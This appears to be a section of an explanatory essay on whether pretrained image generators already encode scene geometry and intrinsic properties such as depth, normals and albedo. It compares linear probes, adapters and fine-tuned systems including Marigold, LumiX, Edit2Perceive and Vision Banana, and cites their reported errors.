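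Nobody seems to have run this experiment on Stable Diffusion. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest substitute in *From RGB Generation to Dense Field Readout*, using FLUX-Klein, a newer image generator built on a transformer. They kept the encoder that compresses the input photograph but replaced the decoder with a linear layer of about 33,000 weights, which reads each position of the transformer's final output separately, as a linear probe does. They trained this layer with and without adapters in the transformer.

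| Mean error for normals | NYUv2 | ScanNet | iBims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformer, linear layer only | 44.30° | 43.55° | 48.16° |
| Transformer with adapter, linear layer | 15.8° | 14.3° | 15.5° |

If you guessed that every point on a pictured ball faces the camera, your average error over the ball's pixels would be 45 degrees. Rooms have different shapes from balls, but an error of 44 degrees suggests that the frozen transformer's output gave the linear layer very little information about normals. With the adapter, the same kind of layer produces excellent normals, so the adapter must have made them readable.

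Even so, Wang and colleagues argue that the pretrained transformer already organises the scene and that the adapter only reshapes it. Training the same system from scratch failed, which shows that the pretrained weights contribute a lot, though the team doesn't claim that only a generator's weights would work. They also estimated the number of independent directions along which the activations vary, which fell from 32.8 for the original picture to between 1.1 and 4.2 after adaptation. This drop would occur whether the adapter discarded colour and texture and kept geometry that was already there or computed the geometry itself, since the target has few dimensions either way.

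This test's main weakness is that the linear layer reads only the end of the network. Hong and colleagues found that normals become harder to read in the last block of a video transformer, where the network produces colours. FLUX-Klein's middle layers could contain normals that its last layer has dropped. Linear probes on the middle layers would show whether the adapter preserves this information or creates it.

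*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) gives good evidence that an adapter can reveal what a model already knows. In language models that accept images, it compared probes on frozen features with adapters trained to make the models state a geometric measurement in words. The average error was 6.59 degrees with the probe and 6.51 with the adapter for Gemma 3, and 7.28 and 7.45 for Qwen-3B. Because the probe could recover the information from the unaltered network, it is reasonable to conclude that the adapter mainly gave the model a way to express it. In Stable Diffusion, the adapter's error is eight degrees lower than the probe's, so this reasoning covers only the part of the map that the probe can also recover.

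### What later models owe to the pretrained generator

Later systems use newer generators and change far more weights than Du and colleagues did. Ke and colleagues trained separate *Marigold* models for depth, normals and two kinds of intrinsic decomposition. *Edit2Perceive* (Shi, Song and Shou, 2025) starts from FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model. *LumiX* uses adapters on the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev.

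| System | What it predicts | Weights trained | Labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marigold* | Depth | Whole U-Net | 74,000 |
| *Marigold* | Normals | Whole U-Net | 77,000 |
| *Marigold* | Albedo, roughness and metallicity | Whole U-Net | 45,000 |
| *Marigold* | Albedo, shading and a remainder | Whole U-Net | 24,000 |
| *Edit2Perceive* | Depth | Whole transformer | 74,000 |
| *Edit2Perceive* | Normals | Whole transformer | 77,000 |
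| *LumiX* | Colour, albedo, incoming light, depth and normals | Adapters with 133.1 million weights | About 3,000 |

Marigold's depth model put 96.4% of pixels within 25% of the true depth on the indoor photographs of NYUv2, and 90.2% on the street scenes of KITTI. Its training data included no real photographs with measured depth. Ke and colleagues point out that none of their training sets contained people, animals or food, yet the models produce convincing maps of all three. The labels can't have taught the network what a cat looks like, so that knowledge must come from the pretrained weights. But the labels may still have taught the network to turn shapes it could already recognise, such as a cat's body and legs, into depth.

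Ke and colleagues also varied the training pictures, which gives more direct evidence about the labels. The scores below are the average error as a percentage of true depth, after fitting an overall scale and shift.

| Training pictures | Error indoors (NYUv2) | Error on streets (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, computer-generated streets | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| HyperSim, computer-generated rooms | 5.7% | 13.7% |
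| Both | 5.6% | 11.3% |

Fine-tuning on street scenes gave more than twice the indoor error of fine-tuning on rooms. If fine-tuning only exposed a finished depth map, training on streets should have exposed it for rooms as well. But Virtual KITTI, the street dataset, has only five scenes, so training on it may have damaged features that the network uses for other scenes. The street-trained model still put 83.4% of indoor pixels within 25% of the true depth, which suggests that much of what it uses to estimate depth is not specific to streets.

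Small adapters show a similar imbalance. *ReVision* (2026) reports that an adapter trained for depth on a frozen image generator had an error of 5.7% on NYUv2, close to Marigold's 5.5%. On KITTI its error was 22.7%, compared with Marigold's 9.9%. Training one adapter on several tasks reduced the KITTI error only to 19.4%. Even a small adapter on a frozen generator may therefore not draw on a general representation of depth, since some of what it learns works much better on some kinds of scene than on others.

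**Albedo and shading.** The evidence that image generators contribute something special is weaker here. Ke and colleagues compared Marigold with a method by Careaga and Aksoy that doesn't start from a diffusion model. On computer-generated rooms, Marigold's peak signal-to-noise ratio was lower for albedo (18.21 against 19.28) but higher for shading (17.62 against 16.82). *LumiX* also did slightly worse than Careaga and Aksoy's method on a standard albedo test, with an RMSE of 0.165 against 0.149.

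However, *LumiX* needed only about 3,000 labelled pictures, while leading decomposition methods use up to 900,000. The clearest benefit of the pretrained generator is this reduction in labels. It is compatible with both views, since good general features would also make learning faster.

One experiment in *LumiX* suggests that its maps reuse part of the generator's original computation. In an attention layer, the queries help determine which positions exchange information. *LumiX* leaves the matrix that computes the queries unchanged and uses the colour picture's queries for all the other maps. Adding an adapter to this matrix as well lowered an automatic score for agreement between the maps from 8.30 to 7.14, and an estimate of human preference from 0.19 to −0.09.

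The developers conclude that changing the queries disrupts what the generator has learned. The original way of relating positions evidently works well for albedo and normals too, which is consistent with a generator that lays out a scene before it fills in the colours. This is weaker evidence that the generator had already learned the values in those maps, because *LumiX* adapts the keys and values with 84 times as many weights as Du and colleagues used, which gives it ample capacity to learn what albedo should look like.

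In Edit2Perceive, Shi and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of the starting weights. They fine-tuned FLUX.1, which makes pictures from text, and FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits existing ones. The two models have the same architecture, and the team used the same labels and training procedure for both. They also repeated the comparison with a penalty on errors in the decoded map for both depth and normals, and with a square-root scale for depth only, which preserves more detail at close range.

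| Test | Training | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 Kontext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, NYUv2 | Basic | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Depth error, NYUv2 | Refined | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Depth error, KITTI | Basic | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Depth error, KITTI | Refined | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Normals error, NYUv2 | Basic | 16.6° | 15.8° |
| Normals error, NYUv2 | Refined | 16.4° | 15.7° |

The editing model performs better every time, so its earlier training still makes a difference after training on the labels. Shi and colleagues argue that editing requires a model to analyse a picture's objects and surfaces, which gives it a better grasp of structure.

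FLUX.1 may be at a disadvantage because it is worse at copying a picture's layout, rather than because it represents geometry less well. Kontext can already take in a picture and return another with everything in the same place, whereas FLUX.1 has to learn this during fine-tuning. On KITTI, the refinements cut the depth gap from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, which fits this explanation. Comparing frozen probes on the two models would help test it, because a probe's output is aligned with the picture from the start.

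In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) make the boldest recent claim that training reveals what a model already knows. They trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to follow instructions such as drawing a depth map in a fixed colour scheme. The resulting model, Vision Banana, estimated depth to within 25% of the true distance for 92.9% of pixels, averaged over four data sets, compared with 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. Its mean error for surface normals was 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the best specialist. It also generated and edited pictures about as well as Nano Banana Pro.

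Gabeur and colleagues call this strong evidence that the generator already had the necessary representations and that training only unlocked them. They mixed the new examples into the generator's original training data at what they describe as a very low ratio, and intended them mainly to teach the output format. But a low ratio can still mean many examples when the mixture is large, and they don't say how many they used. They also don't test another kind of pretrained network with the same examples. The preserved picture quality shows that the new training did little damage, but not whether the generator already represented depth.

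A better argument for their view is that recent generators can draw rough depth and normal maps on request before any such tuning. These models may have learned to do so partly from depth and normal maps in their training data, in which case the ability wouldn't be a by-product of making ordinary pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 offers less support, since Du and colleagues got poor normal maps when they changed only its text input.

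### From a recovered map to the making of a picture

Settling this dispute would not explain how generators use intrinsic information when they make images, which Du and colleagues acknowledge is still unclear. Even if a single matrix recovered accurate normals from all 16 layers of the frozen network, Stable Diffusion might still produce the mug's bright and dark sides from how mugs usually look in its training images, without using those normals.
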